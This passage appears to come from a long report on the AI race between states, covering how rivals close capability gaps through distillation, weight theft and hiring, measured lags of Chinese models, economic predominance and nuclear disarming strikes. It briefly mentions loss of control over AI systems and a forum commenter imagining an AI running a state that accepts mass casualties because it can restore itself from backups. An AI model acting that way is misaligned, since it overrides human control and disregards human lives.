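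A state might also fail to notice a rival's explosion in time. Eth and Davidson point out that most proposals for governing AI rely on tracking computer hardware, and a software explosion would need no new hardware. A state that judged its rival by the number and size of its data centres would see nothing unusual while the gap opened. To know its position, it would need to know what the rival's best internal systems could do, including unreleased ones.

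## How rivals catch up

In Burtsev's model, the gap between two laboratories closes if enough of the leader's progress reaches the follower. In practice, progress spreads through several legal and illegal channels, which have kept Chinese AI companies within months of American ones even though the American companies have far more computing power.

### What a follower can copy

A follower learns a lot just from knowing that something works. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Within months several other laboratories had reasoning models, some of which took several times less computing to train. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, using limited public information. Anson Ho, who gives both examples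 in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), suggests that one laboratory's breakthrough may persuade others to put more effort into the same problem, the way the first four-minute mile supposedly encouraged other runners.

Repeating a result can also take much less computation than reaching it first. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V4 Pro. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested it and found it roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained V4 Pro with about 9.7 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, nearly seven times as many. Epoch calls the GPT-5 figure speculative, and some of the difference must come from eight months of general progress in algorithms, which OpenAI could use too.

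A leader can slow this kind of copying by publishing less about its methods, but it cannot hide the existence of a product it sells. Copying has limits even without secrecy. Ho notes that a company that understood every new method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train its own model, while the leader kept advancing. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) still use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, so copying has not replaced their own research. Leaders also adopt ideas from followers.

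A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, gives rivals the finished system as well as clues to the method. Anyone who downloads the weights can immediately run, study and adapt the model, and the developer cannot take them back. A leader can block this channel by keeping its weights private, as American companies mostly do with their best models. In August 2025, OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b two days before GPT-5, whose weights it kept private. The two models score 140.8 and 150.0 respectively on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Chinese companies more often publish the weights of their strongest models, so American laboratories can learn from them as well.

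A follower that can't get a leader's weights can put many questions to the leader's model and train its own model on the answers, a practice usually called distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, of distilling Claude. The follower can start as soon as the leader's model is on sale, and it does not need much data. Ho reports that about 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 model, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. He guesses that distillation lets a follower reach broadly similar performance with several times less computing, though the evidence is patchy and the saving varies greatly between benchmarks.

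Smaller distilled models also lose more of the original's ability. On a set of competition mathematics problems, R1 solves 79.8%, a distilled model of nearly the same size solves 72.6%, and one about a twenty-fifth of the size solves 28.9%. Distilled models may also perform better on popular benchmarks than elsewhere, and Ho expects followers to need large-scale training by trial and error as well as distillation. A leader can watch for suspicious customers, restrict access or withhold its best models, but all of these lose it business.

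A follower that steals a model's weights gets the whole model, even if the leader never released it. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that theft alone makes a huge advantage unlikely. They cite a framework with five levels of security, the highest of which would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. They doubt that a few months of quick fixes could bring AI companies, which are generally thought to be at level two or three, to four or five. The thief still needs enough skill to use and improve the model, and enough chips to run it. One theft also closes the gap only briefly, so to stay level a state would have to keep stealing or learn to build the next model itself.

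Researchers who change employers take unpublished knowledge with them, such as which ideas failed. Knowledge spreads more slowly this way than by copying a file, and much of the movement favours the leader. Ho estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, adjusted for purchasing power. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. But China trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, according to Segal's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, *The AI Balance of Power*. An American policy that made Chinese researchers unwelcome would lead more of them to take their knowledge to China.

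### What keeps the gap open

Followers cannot copy chips the way they copy software. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI together. By Segal's figures, the United States had about 75% of the world's computing power in AI chip clusters as of May 2025, and China had about 15%. More computing lets a company run more experiments, train larger models and serve more customers. Ho concludes that followers probably cannot make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing.

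The index allows a rough check on this. Cunningham and colleagues use a rule that 2.7 times the training computing adds about 6.5 points, so a tenfold difference should produce a gap of about 15 points. The measured gap between open-weight and closed models in early 2026 was 8 points, which corresponds to about 3.4 times the computing. If the leaders really had ten times as much for training, copying and ingenuity together helped the followers about as much as tripling their training computing would have. That is close to Ho's guess about distillation, although his tenfold figure is for all computing, and the difference in training computing may have been smaller.

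Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, although it has loosened and tightened the rules several times. The controls can limit China's supply because few companies can make these chips. One company, TSMC, produces most of them in Taiwan, including those Nvidia designs. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The Dutch government does not let ASML sell them to China.

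The concentration of advanced chip production in Taiwan also makes the leader vulnerable. A war or blockade around Taiwan would cut off most of the new chips that American companies expect to buy, and a lead that depends on buying more every year would stop growing. China would also lose access to Taiwanese production, but its own less advanced factories could keep working.

Chinese companies get around the controls by smuggling chips and renting computing power from cloud providers abroad. Ho thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because American companies are building data centres at enormous scale and Chinese factories cannot quickly match that. He is less sure about the longer run, when China has better odds of catching up in making its own chips. Tang Jie, the founder and chief scientist of Zhipu AI, has said that the gap between American and Chinese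 AI may be widening.

A company can also keep its best models for its own staff or a few chosen customers. Rivals cannot distil these models and may not know what they can do, though spies might still find out. The company gives up revenue, but it can use the models to speed up its own research while competitors work with weaker ones. Ho considers these gains noticeable but not yet decisive, and expects that to change within a few years. The capability gap could then widen even if the ratio of computing power between rivals stayed the same. Segal expects this to shut out middle powers such as India and the European Union permanently, if self-improving systems arrive and model development continues to need huge amounts of computing, energy and capital.

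### How far behind followers are

Most estimates of a lag look backward, measuring how long ago the frontier was where the follower is now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this from how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier. That forward-looking lag matters more for security, but it has to be forecast.

Epoch AI measures the backward-looking lag on its index. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured it for hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. After testing V4 Pro, CAISI examined another Chinese open-weight model in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a result on cyber skills from October 2026.

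| Measured by | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023, general index | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, January to May 2026, general index | 4 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subject areas | 8 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, cyber | 4 |
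| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 |

Epoch's four-month figure comes from a test that is generous to open-weight models. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. It resampled the benchmark scores many times, recalculated the index each time, and counted the open-weight model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months.

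Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scores 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scores 153.5. By scores alone, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind the frontier. But the margins of error around the two scores overlap widely, so a test that allows for them can treat the models as equal.

The average gap of 8 points also suggests a lag longer than four months. Epoch AI found that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points are about seven months of progress. Epoch adds that four months may be too low because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed laboratories don't always release their best models. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Its private tests may exaggerate the gap somewhat, because outside companies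 that host open-weight models can run them badly.

AISI used two kinds of test. The first gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, that ranged from novice to expert level. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on these as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The second kind simulates an attack on a whole network. In one simulation, which has 32 steps and which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI gives the second result less weight because it has fewer tests of this kind. The simulations also lack the active defenders a real attacker would face.

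The gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured through most of 2025. But AISI warns that the tests cover only cyber skills and can't be used to infer other capabilities. It also says they do not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

Some publications claim that China is much closer. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, says the American lead has shrunk from over a year to two or three months, but gives no source. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index called the performance gap "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model 2.7% ahead in March 2026. That percentage can't be converted into months, and a small difference in scores can correspond to a large difference in ability if most models score near the top of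 the scale.

CAISI's test of V4 Pro shows how the choice of benchmarks can produce a short estimate of the lag. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models that were two months old. CAISI chose its benchmarks beforehand and included some whose questions are not public. It then estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty from which models solved which tasks. V4 Pro scored 97% on one mathematics contest, against 100% for GPT-5.5, but 44% against 78% on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language. Overall, CAISI estimated that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times V4 Pro's.

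CAISI's estimate calls for some caution because CAISI is part of a government that wants to be ahead in AI. But CAISI ran the model on its own servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores. Epoch's estimate that Chinese models lag by seven months on average is also close to CAISI's. For general capability, a lag of six to eight months fits the evidence better than a lag of two or three.

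A single new model can still change how far behind a rival appears. In May 2026 Dario Amodei said that China was 6 to 12 months behind on the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivals the best American models on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judge it capable of many of the coding tasks that produce Anthropic's revenue. But in tests by British and American government institutes, its hacking skills fell significantly below those of the newest frontier models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain the shortfall, which would fit Ho's point that distilled models perform worse outside the tasks their makers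 target.

### Whether a short lag is safe

Paul Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* makes the best-known argument that gradual progress prevents a decisive lead. He expected a "slow takeoff", in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. AI slightly weaker than the most advanced systems would already have transformed the economy, and many actors would have it. Christiano allowed that a 12-month lead might still bring a decisive strategic advantage. But because progress would be so fast, he thought such a lead would be about as hard to get as having aeroplanes 30 years before anyone else.

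Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied in 2019 with *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. He accepted for the sake of argument that AI would be like the industrial revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. A 30-year lead in industrial technology would probably have let a country dominate its rivals, so the equivalent lead in AI would be about four months to three years. Technology companies often have leads of that length today. He put the chance that one project could gain a decisive advantage at 30% or more.

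The two largely agree about what a year's lead would be worth but differ over whether anyone could keep one. The measured lags of four to eight months fall within Kokotajlo's range, but they come from a time when progress is far slower than in his scenario, and his argument needs a lead of that length to last as progress accelerates. In a 2021 review of his own post, he wrote that one of its key arguments was importantly flawed and recommended against including the post in LessWrong's selection of the best posts of 2019.

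Whether the lead survives depends on how much of the follower's lag AI can shorten. Suppose the lag consists of F months of delay that AI cannot shorten, such as waiting for chips or for a training run to finish, and R months of research that it can. If AI makes research s times faster for both states, the lag falls to F + R/s months. Each of those months now contains s times as much progress, so the gap equals sF + R months of progress at the old pace.

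If AI made research ten times faster, a six-month lag made up entirely of research time would shrink to about 18 days. The follower would still be behind by six months of progress at the old pace, so Christiano's reassurance would hold. But if three of those six months were a fixed delay that AI couldn't shorten, the lag would shrink only to 3.3 months, which is equivalent to 33 months of progress at the old pace. The lead would then be shorter than today's but far more dangerous. This calculation also understates the gap, because the follower's AI is weaker and would speed up its research less.

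In this calculation, a lagging state's safety depends on the fast ways of catching up. Theft could keep pace with almost any acceleration in the leader's progress, since copying a file of model weights takes little time. Distillation and copying the leader's methods still require a training run, although better algorithms might shorten it. Hiring takes months, and building chip factories takes years. If the leader kept its models private, secured its weights and had far more chips, its rival would be left mostly with the slow ways of catching up.

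Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI advancing through numbered capability levels. Advocates of racing seem to assume that some level brings dominance over everyone at the level below. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find it more plausible that dominance would require a large lead, such as level 30 against level 15, so a state slightly behind might be safe. They cite Ding and Dafoe (2023), who infer from earlier general-purpose technologies that AI is unlikely to turn quickly into military dominance. On that view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of important weapons, such as drones. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect a state that was falling badly behind to consider sabotage.

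A leader might still get far enough ahead to dominate, since better AI might find better algorithms fast enough to open a large gap. At 14 points a year on Epoch's index, a follower seven months behind trails by about 8 points, the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If progress became ten times faster and the lag stayed at seven months, the follower would trail by about 80 points, two and a half times the distance from the original GPT-4 to GPT-5.5. The index would probably mean little at such scores, and nobody knows how many points would bring dominance.

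At the present pace of AI progress, a state six months behind the leader still has powerful tools. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. A state with such a model can do serious damage and test its own defences. To stay safe if progress accelerated, it would also need to have secured enough computing power beforehand to train new models quickly.

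## From an AI lead to economic and industrial predominance

A state could also turn an AI lead into a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone, by growing until every other economy was tiny beside its own. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* sketches this possibility and suggests that growth in the tens of percent a year could leave laggards far behind within a decade. Tom Davidson develops the idea further in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He points out that the leader would not have to break any international norm, but he calls his conclusions speculative.

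### How growth could accelerate

A shortage of workers limits growth today. A company that doubles its machines without hiring anyone gets much less than double the output, and workers can't be manufactured. AI that did all office work and controlled robots for all manual work would remove this limit. A country could then spend part of its output on chips, robots and power stations, which would do the work of extra people and produce more output to reinvest.

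Reinvestment alone makes growth fast but does not accelerate it. If robots and factories could copy themselves once a year and technology never improved, output would keep doubling once a year. Growth speeds up if a bigger economy also funds more research, and that research lets robots build their successors faster or more cheaply. The growth rate then rises with the size of the economy, and Davidson's argument depends on this.

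Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, written for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), defines "explosive" growth as growth of the world economy by more than 30% a year. The world economy has never grown that fast. Since 1900, income per head in the most advanced economies has grown by about 2% a year. Davidson found explosive growth plausible by 2100 but far from certain, partly because a few unautomated tasks could hold back the rest of the economy.

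Several writers have tried to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could expand, a process they call an industrial explosion. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses the US government's tables of what every industry buys from every other to estimate that physical output would double roughly every year. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. Davidson also expects machines, buildings and equipment to double about once a year soon after AGI arrives. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, describe three phases. AI first directs human workers, then robots and factories reproduce themselves without help, and finally factories assemble products atom by atom. They discuss doubling times as short as a week, with natural resources eventually limiting growth.

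These figures estimate what an automated economy could do, but they are little guide to how soon anyone will have one. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much. In a milder model from RAND, an American research organisation, embracing AI agents adds 3.8 percentage points to annual growth between 2025 and 2045. A country that grew at 5.8% for 20 years while its rival grew at 2% would roughly double in size relative to that rival, which would matter a great deal but fall far short of predominance.

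### From a quarter of world output to most of it

As with AI capability, the ratio between two economies stays constant when both double at the same rate, so a head start changes the ratio only while it lasts. Suppose a state with 25% of world output, roughly the American share, automates its economy some months before any other. The table shows its share when the others begin to automate, assuming for simplicity that their output doesn't grow until then.

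| Time for the leader's output to double | 6-month lead | 12-month lead | 24-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years (roughly the recent pace) | 25% | 25% | 26% |
| 1 year | 32% | 40% | 57% |
| 3 months | 57% | 84% | 99% |
| 1 month | 96% | over 99% | over 99% |

At the recent pace of growth, even a two-year lead would raise the leader's share by only one percentage point. If output doubled every year, a six-month lead, about what American AI companies now have over Chinese ones, would raise the share to 32%. The table overstates the leader's gain because it assumes that the whole economy automates on the first day. Building the first generation of robots could easily take longer than the lead lasts.

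Once other states have automated too, whether shares of world output change depends on the type of growth. If every state's output doubles once a year, a state with a 32% share keeps 32%. In Davidson's accelerating model, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its output, so the bigger economy grows faster and its lead widens.

Suppose the leader produces 60 units, and the rest of the world produces 40 and trades only within itself. When the leader reaches 120, the others produce 60. When the leader reaches 600, they produce 100, and when it reaches 6,000, they produce about 118. The leader's share has grown from 60% to 98%, although the others have almost tripled their output.

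The same arithmetic works against a leader that starts with less than half of world output. If the United States cut itself off with 25%, the other 75% could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson therefore thinks a country needs more than half of world output before the feedback works in its favour, and he considers it plausible that the leader in AI would reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he reckons that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. A 25% share cannot itself rise eightfold, but if American output rose eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, from one third to eight thirds, the American share would be 73%.

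Under the table's assumptions, a state with a quarter of world output needs a lead of about 19 months to pass half if its output doubles every year, or about five months if it doubles every three months. A group of states could skip this step, since the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

### Trade and copying

No country makes everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what ASML knows about lithography before it could make more advanced chips. Davidson replies that a sudden break might cut every country's output to a third, leaving their shares of world output unchanged, and that an economy doubling every year would recover in less than two years. But the United States could lose more than other countries because it depends so heavily on Taiwanese chips, and if a leader's share fell below half of world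 output, the arithmetic would favor its rivals.

The objection Davidson finds most convincing is that other countries could copy the leader's technology. China and Japan grew much faster than the United States for decades in the twentieth century by adopting existing technology, and a follower in an automated world could also buy a robot and take it apart. The leader's own companies would help followers catch up. American AI could supply unlimited engineering advice, but most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are elsewhere. Davidson imagines American AI systems teaching German workers to build robots in German factories because it would be profitable. Those robots, and the next generation they built, would then be in Germany.

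To prevent this, a government would have to ban sales its own companies badly wanted to make, and accept lower output at home to gain a larger share of world output. Davidson concludes that the leader probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop technology spreading. He thinks the most likely version is a coalition of the United States and its allies that extends the present chip controls to shut out authoritarian countries. He also considers a scenario in which a small group seizes power and uses obedient AI to run the government and the economy.

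One commenter under the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects secrets to be much easier to keep. If AI systems did all the research, no employee would know anything worth stealing, and a rival could not place a human spy among the researchers. On this view, even a small nation could outgrow the rest with a head start of years, or perhaps months, if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. The argument is good for algorithms but weaker for robots and machine tools, which the leader would have to keep inside its own borders.

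A coalition might also hesitate to shut others out because some of its own members could be shut out next. If 51 people out of 100 with equal wealth could shut out the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson does not think this risk would deter a bloc that shared an ideology, or a single state whose government could prevent a breakaway.

Even a successful leader would eventually run short of land, minerals or energy, and the others could then catch up. Davidson suggests that to keep its lead, the leader would have to claim resources that nobody yet owns, especially in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A state with 90% of world output that took 90% of the solar system's resources would make its temporary lead permanent. He leaves open whether it could take a larger share of those resources than its share of world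 output.

### A simulated rivalry

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, written for RAND, Sytsma (2026) modelled how compounding and copying affect an AI lead. The model has a leader and a follower who differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much computing hardware they have. Better AI leads to wider use, wider use provides experience that improves the AI, and the extra income buys hardware. Copying and hardware shortages tend to close the gaps. Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations that gave the leader an initial advantage lasting 3 to 24 months and drew the other quantities at random from wide ranges.

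The gap between leader and follower closed in about a fifth of the runs. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, which requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. In the remaining runs the gap widened slowly, and the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

These shares are not probabilities, because they depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose. One parameter determines whether a gap in AI quality shrinks through copying or reinforces itself, as in an intelligence explosion. Sytsma drew its value evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so roughly five runs in eight had a self-reinforcing gap by construction. Those runs produced 1,942 of the 2,024 hundredfold gaps, which means that nearly 80% of them ended in extreme dominance, against about 5% of the other runs. The model also assumes that AI can replace human labour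 perfectly and that its owners can deploy it reliably.

Sytsma then let the follower respond once it was five times poorer than the leader. The strongest response combined tight controls on the leader's access to advanced chips with restrictions on its supply chains. It prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the runs where the gap was not self-reinforcing, but in only 12% of the runs where it was. If recursive self-improvement is weak, a state that falls behind economically may still have years to act.

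### Converting AI into power

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, which Jacob Stokes wrote for the Washington think tank in August 2026, deals with more than income. As Il Quotidiano del Sud's *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (2026) summarises it, Stokes identifies five ways in which AGI could shift power between Washington and Beijing:

- faster growth and greater productive capacity
- more influence over the global information environment
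- new military capabilities
- the risk of losing control of the systems
- wider political consequences

His central claim is that having AGI first would not automatically bring supremacy, because a state would still have to convert AGI into growth, political influence and military strength. A state can also gain in one respect and lose in another. For example, a government that automated its economy first could end up weaker than its rival if it later lost control of the systems running that economy.

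Stokes mainly considers what would happen if China reached AGI first, although he does not think AGI is currently a formal national goal for Beijing. China's fifteenth Five-Year Plan refers only to exploring paths towards it. Much Chinese investment goes into robotics and "embodied AI", meaning AI in machines that act in the physical world. Some researchers think such machines could learn general models of how the world works, which would give China a different route to AGI.

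The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has long argued that great powers rise much more by spreading general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, throughout their economies than by inventing them first. An essay in the China Leadership Monitor calls the ability to do this diffusion capacity and gives reasons to doubt China's: earlier information technologies had spread slowly there, regulation got in the way, and skilled AI practitioners were scarce. But the essay dates from the period after ChatGPT's release, and China has since made diffusion a priority. Panellists at a discussion reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) contrasted American companies' emphasis on frontier breakthroughs with China's "AI Plus" strategy of using AI in existing industries.

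China also has much of what an industrial explosion would need at the start. It generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and has the world's largest manufacturing sector. *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?* (CSIS) reports that China's electronics industry installed 83,000 industrial robots in 2024 and its car industry nearly 55,000. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), leadership in embodied AI could in theory become a pillar of China's economic and military power.

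China also has weaknesses. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, finds that Chinese humanoid robots are cheaper than Western ones, but that their costs would have to fall by at least half before they are commercially viable. The robots also rely on foreign high-end components. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard reports that AI deployment is concentrated in Beijing and Shanghai, and that China already has more productive capacity than its own consumers can absorb.

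Davidson and MacAskill raise the possibility that an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI and still achieve industrial dominance, outgrowing the United States despite American supremacy in AI. The two sides may also depend on each other for some time, with the best models and chip designs in one country and most of the factories in the other. The leader in software would then need its rival's industry, or years to build its own, and the follower could use those years to catch up in AI.

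### What predominance would mean for a smaller nuclear power

If one state came to produce 90% of the world's output while a smaller rival kept its nuclear weapons, the rival could still be as hard to attack as before, and its citizens could be richer. North Korea's economy is roughly a thousandth the size of America's, and its government has survived decades of American hostility and sanctions. This is imperfect evidence, since North Korea also has Chinese support and artillery within range of Seoul, but it shows that a huge economic gap does not by itself disarm the poorer state.

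Much poorer societies without such a deterrent have fared worse. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth* puts Mali's income per head at about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and about a twenty-fifth today. Between those dates, France conquered Mali with weapons that French industry could make and Mali's could not. The economic gap became dangerous to Mali once France turned its output into arms and chose to use them.

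If two blocs had similar populations but the leader produced a hundred times as much, it could match the follower's entire economy by spending 1% of its output on weapons. Mass-produced drones and missile interceptors might then threaten nuclear forces that better software alone could not. The leader could also spend more on research. OpenAI, in a paper on international security, imagines AI speeding up progress in undersea sensing tenfold by 2030, so that in 2040 navies face detectors that nobody had planned for when they ordered their submarines.

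Economic dependence could hurt citizens earlier and without any weapons. A state that supplied nearly all chips, medicines and software could demand concessions by threatening to withhold them. A threat of nuclear retaliation would be no more credible against an embargo than against a blackout. So a government on the security-only standard would have reason to maintain its own supplies of food, power and essential medicines, and enough industry to maintain its weapons, even if that made the country poorer.

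A lagging state would probably have time to respond before its rival became industrially predominant. A software explosion could happen inside existing data centres, but an industrial one would require mines, factories and power stations that satellites can see. In Sytsma's model runs, the leader took about ten years on average to reach a hundredfold gap, even with a self-reinforcing AI lead. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States prepare for such a period by making its AI industry more resilient and developing counters to rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race. A smaller state could do much the same for as long as its deterrent survived.

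## Whether a leader could disarm a nuclear-armed rival

A much poorer state can stay independent as long as its nuclear weapons would survive an attack. To remove that protection, an AI leader would have to make retaliation impossible or too weak to matter. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official who worked on technology competition with China, described three ways to do this. The leader could find and destroy the whole arsenal, which strategists call a "splendid first strike". It could cut the command and communications networks that carry the order to launch. Or it could build missile defences strong enough to stop the retaliation.

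Aschenbrenner expects superintelligent AI to be able to find a rival's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) take this claim seriously but doubt it. They note that the first nuclear weapons contained no computers and that missiles can still work with 1950s technology, so an AI hacker has less to attack than in most modern systems.

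### How certain an attacker would have to be

Suppose a rival keeps its weapons on 100 launchers and submarines, and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37%. To have a 99% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a 99.99% chance of destroying each one.

| Chance of destroying each target | Chance of destroying all 100 | Average number of survivors |
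|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 5 |
| 99% | 37% | 1 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 0.1 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 0.01 |

One survivor could be enough to ruin the attacker. Winter-Levy says a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

In practice the failures would be correlated. A flaw in the attacker's method for finding submarines would probably affect its search for all of them. If the strikes all succeeded or failed together, a 99% chance of destroying each target would also be a 99% chance of destroying every target, but in the remaining 1% of cases the attacker would face the entire arsenal. The attacker could not tell beforehand which of these situations it was in.

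Strategists disagree about whether an attacker needs to destroy a rival's entire nuclear arsenal. Winter-Levy says the dominant view among academics is that destroying 90% of Russian or Chinese weapons would be close to pointless, because the remaining 10% would still devastate the United States. The rival view, damage limitation, has long been American policy. Its supporters think that losing twenty cities is far worse than losing two, and that being able to limit the damage makes American threats more believable. The dispute is about how much loss a government would accept, so technology cannot settle it.

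The lead a state needs to disarm a nuclear-armed rival may depend on the losses its government will accept. A commenter on the forum post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* wrote that AI systems could restore themselves from backups after a war, so an AI in charge of a state might accept the destruction of 99% of its own side. The post's author replied that a government that cares about its civilians needs a much larger advantage before it will attack than one that does not. If that is right, the same technical lead could be harmless under one government and decisive under another, so a state that owes its citizens protection has to consider who might hold the lead later.

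### Why nobody can rehearse the strike

A success rate like 99.99% would be very hard to establish even for something engineers could test. To show with 95% confidence that a method fails no more than once in 10,000 attempts, they would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. No state can run such trials on another state's nuclear forces.

The political scientist James Fearon argues that a disarming strike would be "one off," idiosyncratic and untestable. This point is central to his chapter *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, in a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. He contrasts such a strike with running a national air traffic system, whose operators find out when something goes wrong because they handle flights every day. A disarming strike would need thousands of uncertain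 steps to succeed together at the first attempt.

An attacker could test some parts of a disarming strike, for example by following a submarine in peacetime or firing interceptors at its own missiles. But it would have no record of any submarine it failed to detect. It also could not know how the rival's forces would behave in a war, when they might use decoys and tactics they had kept hidden. Winter-Levy points out that testing malware on the rival's real command network might look like the beginning of an attack, so the attacker would have to practise on a model of a network it knew only imperfectly.

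Fearon accepts that AI could improve the simulations, but he argues that without real events to check the forecasts against, nobody could easily tell whether they had become better or badly misleading. Lalwani asks listeners to imagine telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to decide whether to believe it, and then whether to launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons on that basis.

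This is a strong argument against a deliberate attack by a cautious government, but a weaker one against an attack by a reckless government, which might trust its AI because the system had been right about many other things.

### Finding and destroying the weapons

Submarines are the hardest targets. The oceans are vast, and seawater blocks radar and almost all other electromagnetic signals. Navies therefore rely mostly on sound to find them, but only low-frequency sound travels far. Submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another underwater.

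AI might help an attacker find submarines by combining many weak signals. Winter-Levy describes a system that would merge sonar recordings with readings from magnetic detectors, which sense a submarine's steel hull, and from radar satellites, which might detect the faint wake a submarine leaves on the surface. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) describes another method, satellites with lasers that could detect even a stationary submarine down to about 200 metres, though only in clear weather. Pimpale acknowledges that satellites would reveal positions only for a time, so the attacker would need to follow a submarine with underwater drones to keep track of it.

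Today's drones have limited endurance and cannot communicate far without revealing themselves. To watch every ocean, an attacker would have to put sensors in waters where the rival could sabotage them. The rival could also jam the sensors, or play submarine recordings through underwater loudspeakers to create false targets. Russia and China can keep their submarines near home and protect them there. Fearon relays a suggestion that countries worried that their missile submarines might be found at sea could put them in large lakes, such as Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai.

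Tom Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain a reliable means of retaliation for the next 20 years and beyond. That period includes the mid-2030s, when Pimpale thinks disarming strikes could become possible.

A surprise in basic science could upset such a forecast. Superconductors, which conduct electricity without resistance, make extremely sensitive magnetic detectors, but they need very low temperatures. OpenAI's *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI is beginning to show promise in the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures. Nobody has confirmed a breakthrough, but one would make these detectors more practical at sea.

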